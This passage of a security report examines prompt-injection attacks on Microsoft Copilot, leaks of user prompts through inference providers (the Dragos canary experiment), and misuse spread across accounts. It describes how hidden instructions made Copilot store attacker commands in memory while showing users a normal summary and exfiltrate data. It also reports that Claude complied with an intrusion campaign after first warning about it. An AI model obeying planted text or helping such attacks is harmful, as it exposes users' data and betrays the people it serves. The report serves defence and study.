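CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers found part of the attack by repeatedly asking Copilot why it couldn't work. Copilot's answers mentioned an undocumented setting that made a request run as soon as a page loaded. In a separate attack, which was indirect injection in the strict sense, hidden text on a web page made Copilot save the attacker's instructions in its permanent memory while giving the user a normal summary. Changing a password didn't remove the instructions, and Copilot read them in each new conversation until the user found and deleted them. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a different set of Copilot flaws, now fixed, that also combined memory with data theft.

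*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from the team that found EchoLeak, by then acquired by the security company Cato Networks. Each attack began with an unread email, as EchoLeak had, and Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions stopped none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacks sent data out by using Copilot's ability to show images, save documents whose links Microsoft's own systems would later open, and run code in an environment that was supposed to have no network access.

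Microsoft fixed the program-code flaw four to seven weeks after the report and the image flaw after at least about three months. Both repairs were fairly quick, and customers had nothing to install. However, SearchLeak had already sent data through Bing, and Cato reported another route through Bing after Microsoft had fixed the first. Closing one route therefore gives little protection if the model still follows strangers' instructions and the product has other ways to send data.

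Official severity scores don't reliably rank these cases. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft called SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. CoSnitch, which affected consumers, scored 8.8, according to UNU.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

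All the cases in the table are demonstrations by researchers. Nassi and his colleagues attacked only their own accounts. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no real attacks using ReLeak.

This is only partly reassuring, because these thefts leave few traces. Varonis notes that the web request carrying stolen data looked like any other page Copilot fetched for a user, and that a change to Copilot's memory left no entry in the logs that security staff normally check. Microsoft can see more than its customers can, so its statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than an outside company's failure to find victims. Aim, Cato and Varonis sell protection against such attacks and benefit when customers take the danger seriously, but their technical findings are still credible, since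 Microsoft fixed the flaws.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that defences could bring them down to between very low and medium. These ratings are less informative than they seem, because they are judgments and don't measure how often attacks succeed. The team judges an attack's likelihood by scoring it from 0 to 3 on six questions, including how much equipment and skill it needs, and averaging the scores. For example, an attack might need a laptop (3), no special skill (3), less than a day's preparation (3) and the victim's email address (2). It works at any time (3), once the victim asks an everyday question (2). The average is 16/6, or about 2.7, which counts as "very likely". If the attack opens a window in the victim's home, the damage counts as "severe" and the overall risk as "very high".

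But this score measures how easy an attack would be, not how many people want to carry it out, and attackers may find other methods easier. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that the industry's relaxed attitude comes partly from how rarely such attacks have been seen in real use. The case for acting early is that an attack this easy could quickly become common once criminals find a way to profit from it.

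### Training the model to resist

The most direct defence is to train the model to rank its instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes one version in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks retrieved text. Training teaches the model to treat a command in a web page as information about the page.

Such training probably explains part of the large difference between models in the 2026 competition described earlier, where 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even the lower rate leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

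1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

When each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed within eight attempts. Training lowered that chance to 0.5%, so the attacker now needs 139 attempts for the same odds, about 17 times as many. The extra work may deter someone targeting a single small business. It is a weaker deterrent when the model runs in a thousand products, because a successful attack may be reusable in many of them.

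The 0.5% is an average over many attempts, most of them poor, so it does not measure each user's chance of becoming a victim. A low average mainly means that good attacks are hard to find. The few texts that succeeded against Claude often worked again, so once an attacker has one, later victims are much less well protected than the average suggests.

### Filters and their errors

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks text for hostile instructions before the main model reads it. It can help against crude attacks and copies of known ones. EchoLeak and ReLeak show that a careful attacker can word instructions so that the filter misses them.

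Greshake and colleagues identified a dilemma for anyone building a filter to catch hidden instructions. A simple filter may not understand an instruction the attacker has encoded, though the more capable main model may decode and follow it. A filter capable enough to decode the instruction may also be vulnerable to it.

Filters also have to let ordinary mail through. Suppose a company receives a million emails, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter catches 95 of the hostile emails and misses five, but it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. That is about 1,000 innocent emails, so roughly nine out of ten warnings are false. If staff respond by making the filter less strict, more attacks will get through.

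Published test results can make filters and similar defences look better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of them had found success rates near zero. Those tests had mostly used fixed sets of attacks, while a real attacker can change the text until it works.

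### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Other defences try to limit the damage when the model follows the wrong text. The oldest is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. Suppose only four of an assistant's ten services contain text from outsiders and only three can send data or take actions, with email in both groups. There are then 4 × 3 − 1 = 11 routes between different services instead of 90. Varonis likewise advises companies to disconnect apps that Copilot doesn't need.

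Removing an assistant's access makes it somewhat less convenient, since people buy assistants to connect their mail, files and calendars. Customers also can't remove access they don't know about. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let a company's administrators prevent EchoLeak, because the data left through part of Copilot's normal display.

An assistant can ask the user to approve an action, such as sending an email or opening a window, before taking it. Google extended such confirmations after the Gemini study, and also introduced stricter handling of web addresses and better filters. Confirmation works best for actions that are rare and easy to understand. A baker who asks about Thursday's meetings and then sees "Open the bedroom window?" will probably refuse, but someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day may stop reading them. Confirmation also protects only against actions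 the developer thought to include. In EchoLeak, the browser sent the data while loading an image, and people don't normally expect to approve image loading.

A more thorough approach uses the software around the model to rebuild the separation that databases have between commands and data. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses two models. One turns the user's request into a short program, without access to the retrieved text. The other reads the retrieved text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a set of rules before carrying it out.

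For the baker's question, the first model might write a program that finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the proposed time, looks it up in the calendar and shows the result. The second model reads the email and returns "Thursday at ten". If the email also contains an instruction to forward the invoices, they aren't forwarded, because the program has no forwarding step and the second model can't add one. If the baker had asked the assistant to send a reply, the rules could still stop the reply from including data that the supplier has no right to see.

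In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested a defence called CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. For a company that handles medical records, the guarantee may be worth completing fewer tasks. But a consumer product that fails more often than its rivals may lose customers, few of whom will know that it is safer.

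CaMeL shows that Schneier's pessimism applies more to the model than to the whole product. The model doesn't have to be perfectly obedient if ordinary software can block the harmful action. But the guarantee covers only the actions and data flows that the software checks. A browser that loads images without that check could still leak data, so the developer has to find every way data can leave the product.

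The design also doesn't prevent the assistant from acting on false information. If the supplier's email gives a false bank account number and the baker asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the program may follow the steps the baker intended and still send the money to a thief, unless a rule or a person checks the account. Planted text can also slant a summary without triggering any tool, which matters for influence campaigns. Requests such as "do whatever the supplier needs" are even harder to handle safely, because the program can't be completed until a model has read the supplier's email. The developer must then have the assistant refuse the request, ask the baker about each step, or let the email influence what it does.

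## How user data leaks between the application and the model

An attacker can steal data through planted instructions only if the model follows them. Data can also leak from any company that handles a request, even when the model works as intended. Customers share machines and software with one another, so one fault can expose many customers' data.

### Who can hold a copy of a request

Encryption protects a request as it travels between companies, but each company normally has to decrypt the request to process it. In the bakery example, every company on the route could read the supplier's emails.

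| Holder | Why it may keep a copy |
|---|---|
| Application developer | To show users their past chats; to debug the product |
| Monitoring company hired by the developer | To find errors and measure use |
| Router | To bill customers and settle disputes |
| Reseller of model access | To bill customers; if dishonest, to look for secrets |
| Inference provider | To speed up repeated requests, test software and check for abuse |
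| Cloud company that rents out the machines | To make backups |
| Model provider, if the request reaches it | To check for abuse; to train later models |

Billing is a weaker reason than debugging for keeping the text of requests. A router needs only the number of tokens to work out a bill. Debugging is harder without the text, since an engineer has to see the question to find out why an answer was wrong. Providers also use caching, which means storing and reusing the calculations for text that many requests share, such as a long system prompt.

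A supplier can leak only the user data it receives. In 2025, hackers broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, and took some API users' names, email addresses and locations, but no prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes how 302.ai, a service that offers access to many models, left 17.6 million files open to outsiders, including more than 144,000 chat logs. The investigators who found the exposed files did not confirm that anyone had used them maliciously.

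### How the chances add up

The formula for repeated attacks also works for leaks. With k holders that each independently expose a request with probability q, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Five parties might hold the baker's request: the application developer, its monitoring company, a router, an inference provider and a cloud company. If each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Without the router and the monitoring company, it would be about 3.0%. The 1% is invented, since nobody has measured the actual rate across the industry.

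The formula assumes that the holders fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose all five store their copies with the same cloud provider, and the copies can leak only through a break-in there. The chance of exposure is then 1%, lower than before. But the break-in would also expose the requests of every other customer whose data is stored there, so sharing a provider makes leaks rarer but larger, as sharing a model does with flaws.

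One leak can also cause another. If a stolen request contains a password for the developer's servers, the thief can use it to break into them, and the chance that the data held there is exposed is then well above 1%.

Some holders are also more likely to leak data than others. If four holders each have a 1% chance of a leak and the fifth is a careless reseller with a 50% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 52%, nearly all of it from the reseller. A developer may not know how many holders there are, because a company on the route can forward requests to another without disclosing it.

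### The Dragos experiment

The best evidence about these routes comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens. A canary token is a unique fake secret whose use reveals that someone has read the text containing it. The experiment ran from July to November 2026. The tokens included passwords, web links, server names and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS (Cornelißen, *Dragos*, 2026).

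The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts. A thief who tried one set off an alarm, and Dragos could then look up which prompt had contained the key, and when and to which service it had sent that prompt.

#### Three breached providers

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed them alongside the bait requests.

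In the largest breach, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each key in a single request. The attacker stole all of these requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Within hours in some cases, the attacker was testing keys, searching for more passwords and trying to create new user accounts to keep access. One attacker also seems to have had access to two of the providers' systems at once, a kind of dependence that the simple formula leaves out.

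Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag, which asks the provider not to store them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as writing that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

Dragos did not name the three providers, but Together AI, an inference provider, has described a theft that included some of the bait. The company had saved samples of customers' prompts from four days in June and July in a private online repository. It used them to test its software and did not need them to answer the prompts. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company's AI coding agent then published a credential for that repository by mistake. Together's scanner detected the exposed credential and the company withdrew it, but an outsider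 had already downloaded the samples. The intruder searched them for credentials and tested the ones it found, five of which were Dragos's canaries.

#### Resellers and hidden forwarding

Sellers of model access can read users' prompts without breaking into anything. One marketplace sent each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered very low prices and logged the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, working from a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

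The same person tested a key that Dragos had never sent to the marketplace. Dragos had sent it to a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without disclosing this. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. When Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it could not identify. A developer who reads the privacy policy of every company it knows about can therefore still miss the one that leaks data.

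#### A model provider that opened the links

Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab opened secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. It opened them in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The lab also opened links in prompts sent to American companies hosting its models, so those prompts had gone back to the lab.

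Dragos's write-up did not name the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax, a Chinese model provider, as the company whose systems had exposed data from users who had opted out of storage. OpenRouter had already emailed its customers about MiniMax's models. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that someone had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests.

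According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Novita, another inference provider, separately confirmed that it had forwarded some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own API.

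The delay of several days fits MiniMax's account, because a system can open a link that late only if it has stored the link. But storing links from requests marked zero data retention would still break the promise as most customers would understand it. The explanation also doesn't obviously cover everything Dragos saw. Software on another cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for that lab's models. Checking for dangerous links doesn't clearly require this.

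In another incident, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on six devices. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters and concluded that whoever posted it had a copy of the full prompt. If that person worked at MiniMax, the stored links would be a simpler explanation, since searching the log for those eight characters would have revealed the rest.

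#### OpenRouter's response

Dragos published its findings on 19 November. Three days later, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. OpenRouter notified all customers who might have been affected and said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

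OpenRouter withdrew the status from the 125 endpoints because Dragos had flagged some of the providers and, for others, as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of leaks. By 1 December it had not named the three providers it removed, and they may not be the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously, look for hidden forwarding and require evidence before it restores an endpoint's status. These checks would be a real improvement on trusting each provider's written policy, the weakness that Dragos exposed.

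#### What the results can't tell us about other providers

Attackers took every request in certain periods from one provider, so the risk at that provider was 100% during those hours. Dividing the couple of hundred keys stolen in the largest breach by two million prompts gives a leak rate of 0.01%, but that figure averages across services and months and doesn't describe anyone's actual risk.

A provider may be unsafe even if no canary went off. Suppose Dragos had sent a provider 10,000 prompts and seen no alarm. If every theft set off an alarm and thefts were independent, a standard statistical rule would put the exposure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If thieves used only one stolen secret in a hundred, that limit would rise to 3%. Thieves who wanted business plans or medical records might never try a key. Thefts also come in bursts, so an attacker could have spent a week inside the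 provider between two rounds of tests.

Opened links are also weaker evidence of theft than tested keys, because security software opens links to check them. Someone who uses an AWS key to look for more passwords clearly means to steal. Dragos recorded large American providers returning to links too, one of them more than two months after a single request to its search service. That provider must have stored the link, which may or may not have broken the terms the customer had agreed to.

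The findings about particular incidents are credible, even though Dragos sells security products and gains from publicity about such dangers. Together, Novita and MiniMax each confirmed part of the story, although doing so somewhat hurt their reputations, and OpenRouter dropped three suppliers after its own investigation. The findings can't support a ranking of providers, however.

### What zero data retention covers

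Services that offer "zero data retention" may still store some user data. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* once defined the term as a provider not storing data "for any period of time". OpenRouter's newer definition rules out routine storage after processing but makes an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material, and the company planned to screen all requests for such material from late October 2026. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* has a similar exception for flagged images. OpenAI's developer documentation adds that the setting keeps customers' content out of the logs used to detect abuse, but that some functions may still store data they need to work.

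On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on requests but still allows those that only store them.

Even if a provider keeps its promise not to store requests, an attacker who breaks in can still copy them as they pass through. The promise greatly reduces the harm from a short break-in. If a provider stores requests for 30 days and an attacker has access for two, the attacker can take 32 days of requests, compared with two days if nothing is stored. But the promise makes little difference if the attacker stays for 120 days, because they can take 150 days of requests with storage and 120 without it. At least one of the breaches that Dragos found had lasted for months.

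Storing requests also helps a provider notice when someone spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, a use that many customers would support. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping business customers' requests to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, and later planned to let some of these companies hold the records on their own servers. OpenAI was testing a system meant to send it a narrow warning about misuse without storing customers' data. If it works, providers won't have to choose between detecting misuse and leaving data unstored, but customers will have to trust another piece of software that reads their requests.

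### Leaks between customers who share a system

One machine may answer requests for thousands of customers in a day, relying mostly on software to keep their data separate. Each request carries an account number, which the software uses to select the conversations, files and settings to load. A software error can send one customer's data to another, even if every company has stored the data as it promised.

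In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported a flaw in ChatGPT that could let data cross from one account to another. According to *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026), an attacker could take over a victim's session, the logged-in connection between a user and the service.

Shared caches can also leak data. A request that begins with text already in the cache gets a faster answer, so if two companies share a cache, one could send guesses at the start of the other's system prompt and time the replies. A fast reply suggests somebody has already sent the same words. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this but costs more, because the provider has to repeat calculations whose results it could have reused.

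A breach at an AI provider can expose people who have never heard of that provider. Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two break-ins in the autumn of 2026. The first involved unauthorised use of internal credentials. In the second, on 24 October, someone broke into an outside cloud company that hosted machines for Fireworks. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the second breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026) reports that the files included some conversations with the AI feature in Notion, a note-taking application that used Fireworks.

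The software that connects applications to models can fail in the same way. In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets programs call many companies' models in one format. A package like this runs inside the application, where it can read requests before they are encrypted, as well as the API keys used to access models. Switching to a different model, or to a provider that stores nothing, does not protect against a tampered copy, so applications built on different models can share this weakness.

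### Which protections help

#### Separate keys and storage

A developer with a thousand customers can keep all their chats in one database under one encryption key, or give each customer a separate store and key. A thief who gets the shared key can read everyone's chats, while a thief who gets one customer's key can read only that customer's chats, unless the thief can also reach the system that hands out the keys.

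Encrypting stored data limits the size of a leak from storage. It does little against someone who controls the server running the model, because the server needs readable text to compute an answer. The attacker in the largest Dragos case copied requests as they arrived, so encrypted storage would not have stopped the theft.

#### Hardware isolation

Some processors support confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The customer's software can check which program is running there before it sends any data. Confidential computing is the strongest of these protections against a dishonest host or cloud employee.

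A protected environment doesn't secure data against flaws in the software running inside it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited such a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran its models. The intruder took control of one server on 8 November and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users and data from 18 agents that ran outside the protected environment.

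NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to the SGLang project, which could help other users of the software. Hardware isolation still keeps user data from several parties that could otherwise steal it. Customers should ask who maintains the software inside the protected area and how much of the service runs outside it.

#### Sending less data

An application can reduce the harm from leaks by sending the model only the text it needs. The bakery assistant could find the supplier's latest email, remove the bank details and the quoted messages below it, and send only the part about prices and Thursday's meeting. A leak would then do less harm at every company that handles the text, including those the developer doesn't know about.

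Choosing what to remove is difficult because the application has to decide what matters before the model has read the text. If it removes too much, the answer may be wrong. Passwords and access keys are easier to handle, since answering a question rarely requires them. After the MiniMax findings, the reseller Atlas Cloud told customers to treat everything secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed, and to cancel any secrets that had leaked.

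Sending user data through fewer companies also reduces the risk of leaks. Dragos advises developers to choose their inference providers themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces and test whether a privacy setting changes where their requests go. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer keeps the data away from outside companies, but the cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950. Dragos recommends that most teams use this option only for their most sensitive work.

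#### Canary tokens

Developers can plant canaries in their own requests, as Dragos did. If a thief steals text containing 20 canaries and has an independent 10% chance of trying each one, the formula for leaks gives the developer about an 88% chance of detecting the theft. With five canaries, the chance falls to about 41%. The developer also has to use different canaries for each route to find out where the leak is.

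Canaries don't prevent theft, and they don't detect thieves who never use what they steal. Now that Dragos has published its method, careful thieves may also learn to avoid suspicious keys. But three providers had intruders without knowing it, and a planted key costs almost nothing. An early alarm gives customers time to replace their passwords, though the baker's correspondence would already have been stolen.

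## How misuse is spread across applications and accounts

A company that receives a harmful request knows which account sent it, but often not who wrote it. The account may belong to a developer whose product the writer used, to an intermediary, or to a victim of credential theft. One person can also split an activity across many accounts so that none looks unusual.

### What the provider sees

Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. Each key for the service has 52 letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against people it accuses of using stolen keys. Anyone who sends a valid key can get an answer from the models, and Microsoft bills the key's owner.

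| How the request arrives | Whose account it is | What the provider can learn about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | The writer's, perhaps under a false name | Text, payment details, network address, past requests |
| Through an application | The application developer's | Text and system prompt; a user code if the developer sends one |
| Through a router or reseller | Usually the intermediary's | Text; often neither the application nor the writer |
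| With a stolen key | The victim's | Text and the thief's network address, mixed in with the victim's own traffic |

Honest companies also hide their users from providers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal that serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day. Employees sign in with an internal credential, then the gateway adds the outside provider's key and records who made the request. PayPal can trace a harmful request to one employee or application, while the provider may know only that it came from PayPal. For some uses, the gateway also replaces personal details with codes before the text leaves the company.

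### Microsoft's case over stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images. It concluded that a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group obtained them all, but thieves often find keys in code that developers published by mistake.

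Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a division of labour within a group the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote tools for abusing generative AI, others supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and the customers used them to make images, many of which were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented. Requests went through a relay that added a stolen key and forwarded them to Azure, where they arrived under the name of a legitimate Azure customer.

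Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images. It also traced three people who used the stolen access but apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so a filter for harmful images would not have caught them.

Azure ordinarily checks for abuse with software that flags harmful content and repeated patterns, and employees review what it flags. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. If the abuser is using a stolen key, the email goes to the victim, who can cancel the key but probably can't identify the thief.

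Microsoft learned more by suing ten unnamed people in December 2024 and obtaining a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Members then began blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. This account rests on Microsoft's allegations rather than a court's findings.

### Why many accounts hide one activity

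Suppose a provider's software flags suspicious requests, and an innocent account gets two flags a week on average by chance. Staff review any account that gets ten or more in a week. If the flags are independent, about one innocent account in 21,500 reaches that threshold in a given week.

Suppose each account normally averages two flags a week, staff review any account that reaches ten, and a fraudster's work adds 40 flags a week. If the fraudster uses one account, its expected total is 42, so staff will almost certainly review it. If the fraudster spreads the work evenly over 20 accounts, each with a different product, each account averages four flags, and the chance that at least one reaches ten is about 15%.

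A provider that knows the 20 accounts belong together can add up their flags. Twenty innocent accounts would average 40 flags in total, but the fraudster's 20 average 80. If staff review any linked group of 20 with at least 68 flags, they will catch the fraudster in about 92% of weeks. An innocent group will reach 68 even less often than a single innocent account reaches ten.

It is hard to know which accounts' activity to combine. A million accounts contain so many possible groups of 20 that some would exceed any reasonable limit by chance. The provider therefore needs a separate reason to link accounts, such as a shared payment card or unusual system prompt. Such links can still be wrong, since thousands of unrelated students may use one university's network address.

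One person's misuse is also hard to detect when many people share an account. If 10,000 people use an application through its developer's account, and each triggers about two flags a week by chance, the account gets about 20,000 flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 141. A fraudster who adds another 40 would go unnoticed. If the developer sends a separate code for each user, the fraudster's 42 flags stand out against the usual two.

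Real account pools can be much larger than 20. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several pools that Chinese AI companies used for distillation. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which would be unlikely to look suspicious.

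Moonshot's own customers had written those requests, believing that Kimi would answer them. Investigators who looked only at the text might have blamed people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic made the attribution itself and competes with Moonshot, but its account includes enough technical detail to make the general method credible.

### Stolen access in recent crime

According to Anthropic, criminals can sell a stolen AI key, use it to run their own work at the victim's expense, and make their activity appear to come from the victim. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

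Other criminals buy access from resellers. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning such an account stops all its customers for a while but doesn't reveal who they are. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude instead sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials.

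Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar trade in anonymous access to paid models. Criminals use automated systems to register accounts, exploit free trials and move to new accounts when the old ones stop being useful.

### One intrusion, two model providers

From December 2025 to February 2026, an attacker divided the work of breaking into several government bodies in Mexico between Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Hackread, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, counted nine breached agencies and 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran about 75% of the remote commands.

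Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used both Claude and GPT models against a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program. The GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. A provider that saw only this analysis and writing could mistake it for ordinary office work. Claude also found a server linking the utility's office network to its industrial systems and tried many passwords on it, but none worked. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial equipment.

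Anthropic had clearer warning signs, since Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. Neither provider stopped the attacker from running thousands of commands, whatever its own systems had detected.

SC Media reports Gambit's figure of nearly 195 million stolen taxpayer records but adds that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

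Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, later studied intrusions in Mexico and Ecuador that it links to Gambit's findings. The attackers had set up NextChat, a free program for using several companies' models from one window. This gave them the full history of their work, while each provider could see only the requests to its own models. The attackers left the server open to the internet, so researchers could read their prompts and scripts.

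### What a provider can notice that a developer can't

A provider that serves many products can connect events that look unrelated to everyone else. Anthropic followed one criminal who used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, though each company alone would have seen only the attack on itself.

Another case involved a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. It advertised its service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for these personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like one for ordinary role-play, and almost nothing in a single conversation revealed the fraud. The studio had also varied the apps' code so that app stores would not connect them. Anthropic could link the accounts behind the apps, and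 it shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

Combining data from several products can also reveal trends. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from its activity in Anthropic's chat product, coding agent and API. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

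Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they treat each account as one attacker, which is not always true. For example, OpenAI (2025) linked a set of ChatGPT accounts used for malware development to one Russian-speaking operator.

Providers can report only the misuse they find, so their reports don't measure how much they miss. A provider also has little direct evidence about misuse of its rivals' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered criminals planning to exploit a previously unknown software flaw and concluded that an AI model, probably not Google's Gemini, had helped them. It based this conclusion on the style of their code, which included an invented severity score. The company behind the model might have found more direct evidence in its logs.

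### Identifying users and protecting their privacy

#### Analysing use without reading every conversation

Software can look for patterns across products without showing staff each conversation. A model first reduces every conversation to a short description without names, such as "asks for replies to send to dating-app matches". Other software groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups above a minimum size.

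If the minimum is 50 accounts, a pool of 5,000 fake accounts making similar requests would probably show up. Someone asking about a rare illness would not, which protects their privacy, but neither would a lone stalker, so a provider needs other methods to find individuals who misuse the model. Some privacy risk remains, because software has to process every conversation and a description can identify someone without naming them, for instance by mentioning the only vet in a small town.

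#### End-user identifiers

An end-user identifier is a code that a developer sends with each request to show which user made it. The provider can then block one abusive user without blocking the whole application. The code doesn't need to contain a name, but it lets the provider link everything a person types into that application.

If all developers derive their user codes from email addresses by the same method, the provider can follow a fraudster across 20 products, but it can also connect an innocent person's questions in a health app with their work in a coding tool. If each developer issues random codes instead, the provider can't match people directly and has to rely on weaker clues, such as similar text. Random codes are the better default because most users are not suspects. Neither method helps much against a criminal relay, which can send false codes.

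#### Checks on customers

Providers can also ask customers to prove who they are. Anthropic can require this when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic also has a verification programme that lets defensive security workers continue tasks its safeguards might otherwise block.

These checks make large pools of fake accounts more expensive, but they are less effective against stolen keys, because a thief benefits from any checks the real customer has passed. Criminals can also steal verified identities. Anthropic describes a group that sent people to a lookalike website, passed them through a genuine identity check for another service, and took over the verified session.

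Identity checks require honest customers to hand over documents, which the provider or a contractor must then keep safe. Some people, such as journalists in authoritarian countries, have good reasons not to hand them over. A provider that checks a developer's identity still learns nothing about the people who use the developer's product.

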